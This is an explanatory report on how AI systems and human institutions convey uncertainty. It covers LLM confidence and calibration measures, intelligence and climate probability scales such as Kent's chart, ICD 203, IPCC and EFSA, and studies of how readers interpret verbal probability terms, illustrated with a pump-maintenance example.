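# How AI systems can communicate uncertainty to the people who rely on them

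## What must happen for a person to understand how sure an AI is?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, read scans, recommend repairs and carry out tasks, and some of what they produce is wrong. Uncertainty communication shows people how far they can rely on a particular answer. The practice is older than computing. Weather forecasters attach percentages to rain, and intelligence services grade their judgements. Since chatbots came into wide use, research has concentrated on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large bodies of text that write fluently on almost any subject, even when their accuracy drops. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that the Columbia Journalism Review ran in March 2025, in which ChatGPT misidentified the source of news excerpts 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never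 declined to answer.

In this report, a signal is any word, number, display or request for help that a system uses to convey how sure it is. An operator is anyone who uses, supervises or acts on a system's output, including a student using a chatbot and a controller in a power station. Linguists call a signal that is a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "I think", an epistemic marker. A hedge is a marker that weakens a claim, and a strengthener is one that strengthens it, such as "I am sure that".

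### From estimate to decision

Four things must happen for a system's uncertainty to inform a person's decision. The system must estimate how sure it is and express that estimate in a signal, and the person must interpret the signal and act on it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, make nearly the same division, with two abilities for the AI and two for the human. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) also treats human uptake as a separate stage, which begins when the signal passes from the technical system into a person's judgement.

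Suppose a maintenance engineer asks an assistant whether a pump bearing will last until the next scheduled stop, and it replies that the bearing is "probably" sound. Opening the pump to check would stop production for four hours, and a failure in service would stop it for ten, so she should leave the pump running if the bearing has more than a 60% chance of being sound. If the assistant's estimate is 70%, if bearings with these readings are sound 70% of the time, and if she takes "probably" to mean about 70%, she leaves the pump running. That is the right decision even if this bearing then fails, because the expected loss is three hours, compared with four for checking.

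Suppose only the estimation fails. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that the bearing is sound, but only 40% of bearings with these readings are. It conveys its estimate accurately by writing "probably sound", and the engineer understands the phrase correctly and sensibly skips the check. Her expected loss is six hours, when a check would have taken four. Expression fails if the assistant correctly estimates 40% but still writes "probably sound", perhaps because training has favoured confident prose. The expected loss is the same, and the engineer can't tell which fault occurred.

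Interpretation fails if the estimate and the word are both right but she takes "probably" for a polite way of expressing doubt, something like even odds. She then expects to lose five hours by leaving the pump running, more than the four it takes to open it, so she opens a machine she should have left alone. If she had taken the word to mean 95%, she would still have left the pump running, because a misreading does harm only when it changes what the reader does. That same misreading would do harm on a pump whose failure loses twenty hours. At 70% she should open that pump, since leaving it running loses an expected six hours against four for opening it, but at 95% the expected loss looks like only one hour. Action can fail even if she reads the 70% correctly. She may work out that she should open this second pump and restart it anyway, because no fitter is free or because the site's form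 has only two boxes, "sound" and "faulty".

Poelitz and colleagues measured something close to these breaks in a single setting. A person describes puzzle pieces to an AI system, which must pick the intended ones from 24 that look alike, and neither partner sees everything the other sees. The model gave its own moves an average probability of 0.97, but 53% of them were right. Prompting the model separately to spread its confidence over the candidate pieces gave a better estimate. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instruction turns. In a study with 210 people, those who saw only the system's ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. That figure should not be attributed to interpretation alone, since the messages contained hardly any sign of doubt to interpret.

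The rest of their study shows why the steps have to be judged together. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge wherever the placement was wrong, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones. Those hedges depended on the researchers knowing which placements were wrong. When the hedges followed the model's own estimates, which barely separated good moves from bad, people deferred to the hedges and their decisions did not improve. Participants judged recorded interactions, so the study shows what they intended to do, not what they would have done with a live partner.

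Uncertainty can also be lost in communication when no AI is involved. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) distinguishes the people who assess an uncertainty from the people who communicate it, and uses the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons as a cautionary example. The intelligence assessments behind the dossier contained warnings about their own limits. The official review of 2004 found that the dossier had omitted those warnings or had not made them clear enough, so its readers never saw the analysts' doubts in full. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no active weapons of mass destruction, so the dossier was wrong as well as too confident.

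### Intrinsic and perceived confidence

Saying that a model is "sure" of something need not imply anything about its inner life. Intrinsic confidence is a matter of behaviour: how firmly the model holds to an answer when someone puts the question again. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimate it by drawing a number of further responses, K, to the same question and counting how many contradict the original sentence:

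$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting responses}}{K}$$

If three of ten further responses contradict the claim that the bearing is sound, the model's intrinsic confidence in the claim is 0.7. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses essentially the same definition. Other researchers estimate confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. Both measures describe the model, not the bearing, so a model that gives the same wrong answer eleven times in a row has an intrinsic confidence of 1 in that answer.

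Faithfulness is the match between a model's intrinsic confidence and the confidence its wording conveys. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of a reply that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The reply is faithful if, in further answers, the model consistently describes him as an American politician but gives different birth years. The year is correct, but that doesn't affect whether the reply is faithful.

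Perceived confidence, at the other end, is the probability that a reader gives to a claim after reading the signal. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call it "human confidence" in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They measured it by showing people a question and a model's explanation, but not the model's own probability, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. In their toy example, the model assigns 0.46 to a wrong answer and the reader, persuaded by the explanation, gives it 0.95. In the experiments, people also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

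### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two ways, and it can be good in one but not the other. One is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out to be true. If eight of ten answers marked 80% are right, the signal is calibrated at that level. If six are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Real systems state many levels of confidence, so researchers need one figure for all of them. The usual choice is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took over from work by Naeini and colleagues two years earlier. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

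$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

M is the number of bins, usually 15 according to *Beyond ECE* (2026), n is the total number of answers, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of those that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. If we add thirty answers marked 60% to the ten above, and eighteen of the thirty are right, the new group has no gap. The original ten have a gap of 0.2 and make up a quarter of all the answers, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

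Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the predictions are grouped into bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calculates an ECE of about 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. The same predictions in ten bins give about 0.18. The effect shrinks with thousands of answers, but a small difference in ECE between two systems may still come from the binning.

An assistant can also have a low ECE but lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it marks each of twenty answers 60% and twelve are right. Its ECE is zero, but the marks don't help an engineer find the eight wrong answers because they are all the same. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and adds that a model that hedges everything it says gives no signal either.

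A second assistant with the same overall accuracy might mark ten answers 90%, nine of them right, and ten answers 30%, three of them right. Its ECE is also zero, but the engineer can now tell which answers most need checking. The standard measure of how well marks separate right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher mark than a randomly picked wrong answer, with ties counting as half. The second assistant's 12 right and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher mark in 63 pairs and ties in 30, so the AUROC is (63 + 15)/96, or about 0.81. Marking every answer 60% scores 0.5, which is chance, and marking every right answer higher than every wrong one scores 1.

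Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, which they argue is too low to filter out errors. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. This is why they want models to answer with an honest hedge instead of declining to answer.

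An operator can correct for poor calibration by keeping a log. If answers marked 80% are consistently right 60% of the time, she can learn to read "80" as "60". A log can't correct for poor discrimination, because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a constant meaning can be learned

The link between the word "probably" and 70% is arbitrary. The philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gives the best-known account of how such links hold. A convention, in this sense, is a regular use of a signal that each side follows because it expects the other to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates Lewis's idea with driving on the right. Keeping left would work just as well, but nobody has reason to switch while everyone else keeps right. Lewis's own example for signals is the church lanterns that told Paul Revere how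 the British were coming, one for by land and two for by sea. The reverse code would have worked equally well, as long as Revere and the man in the belfry both used it.

Lewis's full definition of convention requires that the parties expect one another to conform and that all of this be common knowledge among them. A language model may not expect anything in that sense. Ruth Millikan's rival account requires less. She treats a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because there is a precedent for it, and reasoning plays no essential part. An engineer can leave this dispute unsettled, but she needs reason to think that the assistant will keep using a word as it has so far.

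Suppose the assistant's "perhaps" precedes a right answer nine times in ten. That is an odd use of the word, and she can learn it. After thirty cases, 27 of them right, she reads "perhaps" as 90% and decides well. Liu and Cohan had this possibility in mind when they asked whether models might use markers by a consistent scale of their own, however foreign to human usage. (Across 13 models and 11 datasets they found scales that hold fairly well within a task and drift between tasks.)

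Suppose instead that "perhaps" means 90% for bearings and 40% for seals. With equal numbers of each, her log gives 65%, which is wrong for both and leads her to leave doubtful seals in service on the ten-hour pump. If she notices the pattern, she can keep two logs, though she will need twice as much experience to fill them. If the difference depends on something she cannot see, such as how she phrased the question, she has no way to split the log. Game theory has a formal counterpart to her log in a learning rule called fictitious play. Each player responds to how often the other has made each move in the past, which is rational only for a player who assumes that the other's strategy is fixed.

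A harder underlying problem is that any run of past cases fits many rules, including "one way until today and another way from tomorrow". Philosophers call this Nelson Goodman's grue problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen raised it against theories of how people learn conventions, and that Robert Sugden took the criticism further. Shared habits of expectation usually exclude such rules between people, but a rule of this form can be true of software because a vendor may replace the model overnight.

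### What "stable" requires

A signal is stable if it keeps the same meaning across topics, over time, between users and after updates. That meaning could be either the model's intrinsic confidence or how often its answers are right. A marker might always accompany an intrinsic confidence of 0.7, yet the answers that follow it could be right much less often about seals than about bearings if the model is overconfident only about seals. Liu and Cohan study how markers relate to intrinsic confidence. The engineer needs markers that indicate how likely an answer is to be right, which requires both consistent wording and confidence estimates that are calibrated for each topic.

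The meaning of an AI's "probably" can change over time even if the system stays the same. For example, bearings from a new supplier may give the same readings but wear out sooner, so more of the cases the system labels "probably" turn out to be faults than last year.

The way a model expresses uncertainty can vary between users because conversation shapes its wording. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models identical questions under different invented relationships, such as an employee addressing a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. Both the form of the uncertainty signals and their calibration varied widely. The researchers also cite evidence that a user's own uncertainty influences the model's. People differ in how they use words for uncertainty, but each person tends to be consistent, and the researchers want the same of models. They also want models to adapt their signals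 to individual users, which works against that consistency. If an assistant adjusts its use of "probably" to suit each engineer, each may understand it better, but one who quotes it in a handover note may mislead the next.

After an update, a system's track record may no longer show how often it is right, even if the update improved the system. Suppose answers marked "probably" used to be right 70% of the time and are now right 90% of the time. For the pump whose failure would mean twenty lost hours, the expected loss from leaving the casing shut has fallen from six hours to two. Opening it takes four hours, so the engineer should now leave it shut when she reads "probably". She will keep opening it until someone tells her about the change or she has logged enough new cases to notice.

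## Do people agree on what uncertainty words mean, and do official scales help?

An engineer who logs an assistant's answers can learn how often it is right when it says "probably." Most people have no such log and rely on what the word already means to them. Since the 1960s, psychologists and intelligence officers have studied how people interpret such words, usually by asking them to turn the words into percentages.

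Hancock and Volante (2020), in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, asked 326 students at an American university to place 57 expressions on a slider from 0 to 100, without tying them to any event. "Likely" averaged 67, with a standard deviation of 19, and "possible" averaged 53, with a standard deviation of 20. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of the students placed "likely" below 48 or above 86. Adding "very" to "likely" raised the average by only six points, far less than the students' answers varied for either phrase.

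Part of that spread must be noise. "Impossible" averaged 11 and "always" averaged 85, but few people can believe that impossible things happen 11% of the time. Careless answers about words at the ends of the scale can only err towards the middle, so they pull the averages inward and widen the spread. The study probably overstates how much people differ over what the words mean.

People who use such words in their work agree more, but only on some of them. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark, 1964) reported a survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts matched 41 expressions to odds between 0 and 100, and Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" met this standard, with 90% of the analysts within ten points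 of 75, as did "likely", with 83% within ten points of 70. "Possibly" did not, since only 53% of the analysts came within ten points of its most common value, 50.

Even the 50 is hard to interpret. When a respondent marked several neighbouring figures, Wark recorded their average, so anyone who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10% to 90% got a 50. A respondent with that score may have taken the word to mean even odds or that nobody can tell.

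The policy officers, who read the analysts' reports, consistently gave the words lower values than the analysts. The most common figure for "highly likely" was 90 among analysts and 80 among officers, and for "undoubtedly" it was 100 and 90. Wark circulated the questionnaire informally and warned that office discussion could have biased the answers. Still, a gap between writers and readers is harder to correct than disagreement among writers, because checking a draft with colleagues won't reveal it.

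### Base rates, stakes and the individual reader

How people read an uncertainty word also depends on the event it describes, including how often such events happen anyway (the base rate). Suppose the assistant calls a leak "likely" in two seals, one of a type that leaks every winter and one of a type that has never leaked at the plant. Readers tend to take the first "likely" as the higher probability. That is sensible if the assistant ignored the plant's history, because the reader is adding information the assistant left out. If the assistant already allowed for the history, the reader counts it twice.

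Readers also tend to attach a higher number to the same word when the outcome is more severe. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that context, such as whether the chance is of infection or death, especially affects how readers interpret ambiguous words. Fischer and Jungermann asked in the title of a 1996 paper whether "rarely" means the same for headaches as for blindness.

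This can distort a decision, because the engineer already allows for severity when she multiplies the chance of failure by the hours lost. Suppose the assistant calls a bearing "very likely" sound and means 85%. On the pump whose failure loses twenty hours, leaving it running loses an expected three hours, and checking takes four. If the higher stakes make her interpret the phrase as a 25% chance of failure instead of 15%, she calculates an expected loss of five hours and opens a pump she should have left running.

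Such shifts bear on whether each person uses uncertainty words consistently, which surveys often confuse with whether people agree on what the words mean. Van der Bles and colleagues report that individuals seem fairly consistent in their own use of these words even though they differ from one another, but they also cite studies that dispute this consistency. If individuals are consistent, a table could translate the words into probabilities for each reader, with "likely" as 65% for one and 80% for another. If a reader's "likely" changes with the topic, even a personal table would be unreliable.

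Wark repeated some expressions inside sentences from real intelligence documents and found that the most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the expressions alone. Individuals' answers could still have shifted in opposite directions, so group figures can't show whether each person reads an expression the same way in different contexts. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that even weather forecasters, who are trained to tie particular phrases to particular numbers, vary as much as other people when the context changes.

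### Fixing meanings by decree

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on Yugoslavia for policymakers. Its key judgement was that a Soviet-backed attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a CIA official who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, since he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

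Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first picked eleven phrases and attached odds to them, then decided that the evidence behind intelligence estimates couldn't support such fine steps and that readers wouldn't notice them. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades: almost certain (93%, give or take 6), probable (75%, give or take 12), chances about even (50%, give or take 10), probably not (30%, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7%, give or take 5). The grades leave gaps, so a 15% chance, for example, has no word.

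Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for things that nobody could put odds on, and he banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". He wrote that at a racetrack it is possible for any of ten horses to win, even the one with three legs. Under his rule, analysts use the word to tell policymakers to plan for a contingency, without claiming anything about how probable it is. Hancock and Volante's students gave "possible" an average of 53, which suggests that ordinary readers do take it as a claim about probability.

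The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that he was giving language a false precision and depriving writers of useful shades of meaning. It was also unenforceable, because nobody would tell the director of central intelligence that his handwritten revisions broke the rules. Kent conceded the poets' point that there were probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that they would miss a careful writer's exact meaning. His chart could bind only the people who wrote the estimates, but a convention in Lewis's sense also needs readers to follow it and to expect writers to follow it.

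Later institutions had the authority that Kent lacked. American intelligence agencies now follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires analysts to express likelihood with one of seven terms, each with a percentage range. Each term has a synonym in a second set, and a report that mixes the two sets must note that the paired terms mean the same thing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, adapted the IPCC's scale. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) describe EFSA's version in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

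The four scales compare as follows. Where the wording differs slightly, the nearest terms share a row.

| Term | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | none | 80–95% | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% | 10–33% |
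| Very unlikely | none | 5–20% | 0–10% | 5–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

EFSA also uses "extremely likely" for 95–99% and "extremely unlikely" for 1–5%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* presents the IPCC's and EFSA's scales alongside NATO's, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "highly likely" means more than 90%. Kent listed "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", which he used for probabilities of 87% and up.

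Official scales define the same words differently. A US intelligence analyst would call an 85% chance "very likely", but an assessor at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) would call it "likely". For a 58% chance, the analyst would write "likely" and the assessor "about as likely as not". On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means anything above 66%, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Many readers assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts, and Wintle and colleagues say the intended meaning is not intuitive. EFSA removed the overlap by giving each term an upper limit as well as a lower one.

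These differences can change what an operator does. The engineer should leave the first pump running if its bearing has more than a 60% chance of being sound. If "likely" follows EFSA's scale, she should leave it running, because that range starts at 66%. If it follows ICD 203, the true figure may be 56% or 78%, and she can't tell whether to open the pump. The threshold for the second pump is 80%. ICD 203's "likely" goes no higher than 80%, so she should open that pump, but EFSA's range of 66% to 90% leaves her undecided. If the report doesn't name its scale, "likely" doesn't give her enough information to decide about either pump.

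### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence reports also describe how good the basis for a judgement is, which Kent's chart left out. ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly distinguish direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the evidence behind it. Their example is a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The probability of heads is one half, but if the coin came from a trickster, it may have two heads or two tails. Someone who can't guess which might still give heads 50%, but with much weaker evidence for that figure.

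The engineer needs to know both the likelihood and the confidence when she has time to find out more. Suppose a bearing has a 70% chance of being sound. If that figure is based on thousands of similar bearings, another reading from the same sensor will hardly change it, and she should leave the first pump running at an expected loss of three hours. If it is based on one noisy reading, a second reading might move it to 50% or 90% with equal chances. At 50% she would open the pump and lose four hours, and at 90% she would leave it running at an expected loss of one hour. Her average loss would fall to two and a half hours, so the second reading is worth taking. Since the likelihood is 70% in both cases, she needs to know the confidence to decide whether to check again.

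American agencies adopted this separation after the failure of their October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the counterpart of the British dossier. The estimate contained confidence language that nobody had explained, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. A Senate committee later concluded that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties behind the estimate's judgements. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check whether reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence, and the first version of ICD 203 put that into practice in 2007. The current version bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

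A reader can easily take "high confidence" to mean "highly likely", even though analysts can be highly confident that something has a one in three chance. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Kristan Wheaton, a former professor of intelligence studies, points to a judgement in a national estimate on Iran that carries "high confidence" but gives no likelihood. A reader may infer the missing probability from the word "high".

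Climate scientists sometimes state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, which ICD 203 bans. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes an American government climate report in which extreme high temperatures are "virtually certain to increase in the future", with "high confidence" in brackets at the end of the sentence. None of the tests below compares the two practices, so the ban rests on judgement. In machine learning, "confidence" usually means the probability that an answer is right, which an intelligence analyst would call likelihood. An AI system that reports "confidence: 80%" to an analyst therefore risks the confusion that ICD 203 is meant to prevent.

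### Do readers use the tables?

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have tested the IPCC's scale on the public since the late 2000s. In Budescu, Broomell and Por, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on the probability terms. Their numbers deviated significantly from the official ranges. Wintle and colleagues give the results of a later survey by the same group. Readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time with no conversion table, 19% with the table available, and 30% when the range stood beside the word.

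That survey also found that readers, on average, interpreted both words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Their average best estimate was 54% for "likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 66%, and 44% for "unlikely", which it defines as less than 33%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) is the largest test, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". Participants were randomly assigned to get either a link to the conversion table or the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Consistency with the official meanings averaged 27% with the link and 40% with the range in the sentence. The average overlap between a reader's own range and the official one, a stricter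 measure, was 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the range in the sentence. Readers clicked on the link only about one time in eight. In material that the IPCC (2016) published from an expert meeting in Oslo, Budescu reported that readers in all the samples placed the statements much closer to 50% than their authors intended.

Some of this misreading has more to do with readers' beliefs than with vocabulary. In Budescu's studies, the numbers people gave also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. A reader who doubts the science may give a lower number for "very likely" because she disagrees with the claim, which is hard to distinguish in a survey from misunderstanding the phrase.

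Wintle and colleagues tested a less polarised subject and a scale whose ranges don't overlap. They took eight statements from American intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate, and randomly assigned 924 volunteers to four formats. One group saw the words alone. The second could click through to the ICD 203 table, and the third could hover over a term to see its range in a tooltip. The fourth read the range in brackets after the term. For each statement, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors meant.

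The researchers scored how far each reader's range, from L₁ to U₁, overlapped with the official range, from L₂ to U₂:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\min(U_1,U_2)-\max(L_1,L_2)}{\max(U_1,U_2)-\min(L_1,L_2)}\times 100$$

If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges overlap by 10 points out of a combined span of 19, for a score of 53%. If a reader takes "very likely" to mean 60–70% and the official range is 80–95%, the ranges are 10 points apart in a combined span of 35, for a score of −29%, and a wider gap would lower the score further.

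| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people given the link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight statements. The tooltip did little better, even though the instructions pointed it out. Among people who used these aids at least once, overlap was 44% with the link and 49% with the tooltip, still well below the overlap with brackets. This comparison favors the aids, since the people who used them were presumably more careful readers.

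The success of the brackets shows that people notice and accept a number beside a word, but not that they would decide better with it. A volunteer who simply copied "80–95%" into the answer boxes would score 100% without thinking about Afghanistan. Even with the number there, readers placed almost a fifth of their best estimates outside the range. Just over half the volunteers were Australian. They had signed up for news of a research project, so they were probably keener than most readers of reports. More numerate people also matched the guidelines better, with a correlation of 0.25.

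When readers had no guidelines, 21% of their best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges, compared with 59% for ICD 203's. Wintle and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the IPCC's overlapping ranges. They cite a study by Harris and colleagues in which writing "0–33%" instead of "< 33%" moved readers' estimates further from the middle. So some of the apparent misreading of words comes from a badly written table.

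### Lexicons built from readers' usage

An institution can also base its official ranges on what readers already take the words to mean. Wintle and colleagues call the result an evidence-based lexicon. One way to build it uses membership functions, which score how well a phrase describes each probability, from 0 to 1. If a reader thinks "very likely" doesn't describe 40% at all but describes 85% perfectly, 40% scores 0, 85% scores 1, and probabilities that fit partly score in between.

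In the original method, people rate how well each phrase fits a series of probabilities. Wintle and colleagues used a shortcut, asking 809 people for the lowest, best and highest probability that each phrase could stand for, without context. For each person and phrase, they drew a triangle that rises in a straight line from 0 at the lowest probability to 1 at the best, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the highest. They averaged the triangles at every fifth percentage point to get the group's function for each phrase, and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where the two functions cross.

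Suppose three readers give their lowest, best and highest percentages for "very likely". The first gives 70, 80 and 90, the second 80, 90 and 100, and the third 60, 80 and 100. Each reader's score rises in a straight line from 0 at the lowest figure to 1 at the best. The first reader's score for 75% is 0.5, because 75 is halfway from 70 to 80. The second's is 0, because 75 is below the lowest figure. The third's is 0.75, because 75 is three quarters of the way from 60 to 80. The average is 1.25/3, or about 0.42.

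The neighbouring phrases need the same treatment. Suppose the readers give 60–70–80, 60–70–90 and 50–60–80 for "likely", and for "almost certain" two of them give 90–100–100 and the third gives 80–90–100. The averages are then:

| Probability | "Likely" | "Very likely" | "Almost certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
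| 85% | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

"Likely" still has the highest average fit at 75%, but "very likely" has the highest at 80%. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at about 76%. "Almost certain" overtakes "very likely" at 92%, so in this small lexicon "very likely" means 76–92%. The average fit for "very likely" peaks at 0.67 rather than 1 because no single probability is a perfect fit for all three readers. A flatter peak means more disagreement, so an institution can also use the method to find phrases it should drop.

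The second method, which Wintle and colleagues call peak value, uses only people's best estimates. It counts how many people gave each figure for each phrase and sets the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the figure where their counts are equal. The two methods gave similar lexicons, but membership functions produced narrower and more extreme ranges at the ends of the scale, closer to those in ICD 203.

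The public's usage matched ICD 203 reasonably well. "Roughly even chance" came closest to its official meaning. People gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the standard does, and "almost certainly" a lower one. Their best estimates for "likely" averaged about 75%, above the 67.5% midpoint of the ICD 203 range. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% will overestimate an event that an analyst puts at 58% and, following the standard, calls "likely". An earlier lexicon built from a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts fitted the official ranges worse. Wintle and colleagues suggest that their larger sample may explain the difference.

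Basing a lexicon on how readers already use words has limits. Averaging pulls the most extreme terms towards the middle, so the lexicon may have no word for a 1% chance, which matters to anyone who assesses rare disasters. More terms might help, but people produce only five or six words for probabilities when asked, and they may find a longer list hard to keep apart. An average may also not match any individual reader. The second invented reader never uses "very likely" below 80%, so a writer who follows the new lexicon and uses it for 77% will mislead her. These lexicons are based on phrases shown outside sentences, so they leave out the effects of base rates and severity. They also describe only people's usage, and a language model may use "likely" for a different range of probabilities.

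### Words, numbers or both

A person making a decision can compare a number with a threshold. She can also check forecasts of "70%" against what happens over many cases, which she can't do with "serious possibility." Numbers also expose disagreement. Hancock and Volante recount that in 2011 American estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living at Abbottabad ran from 30–40% up to 95%, and that President Obama called the differences confusing and even misleading. Without numbers, the same thing might have happened as on Kent's board, whose members all accepted one phrase and discovered only afterwards that they had meant different things by it.

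The argument for using words is that most estimates are vague, and a vague word makes that clear. Professionals from doctors to intelligence analysts prefer words for this reason, and Wintle and colleagues quote the worry that figures create an "illusion of rigor". Kent had a similar worry when he gave up his eleven grades. This is a good reason not to write "73%" on thin evidence, but a weak reason not to write "60–85%", which is just as vague as "likely" and also shows the reader how vague the estimate is.

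Words can also imply a recommendation that numbers leave out. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was described as "some possibility" as when it was described as "quite uncertain", although a control group gave both phrases the same numerical probability. A doctor who wants to encourage a patient may find this effect useful, but it is a hazard when an AI assistant reports uncertainty, because a change of phrase can sway the operator's decision even if the probability stays the same. Numerical wording can mislead too. For an event that probably won't happen, Hart and colleagues tell EFSA's communicators to write "95% certain" that it won't, rather than "5% certain" that it will.

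Putting the number beside the word keeps what people like about words, and it is the only format that clearly improved understanding in both Budescu's and Wintle's experiments. Budescu urged the IPCC to adopt it, warning that readers whose interpretations lean towards the middle of the scale would otherwise underestimate the dangers. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that two Indian IPCC authors disagreed over the proposal. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added figures such as "(1/10)" after its verbal terms. Its analysts objected at first that the numbers looked like scientific measurements, but they got used to them, and the unit's director reported that they paid more attention to their judgements.

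EFSA's rule is to put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because English readers interpret that order more consistently. Wintle and Budescu tested only the reverse order, so their results don't show how much putting the number first helps. EFSA also prefers "certainty" to "confidence", which has a technical meaning in statistics, and discourages "about" before a figure, since readers differ over how wide a range it implies. Its writers should make clear that "90% certain" is the experts' joint judgement and doesn't mean that 90% of experts agree. They should also give rates as counts, for example by saying they are 90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep will catch a virus, so that readers don't confuse the rate with the certainty.

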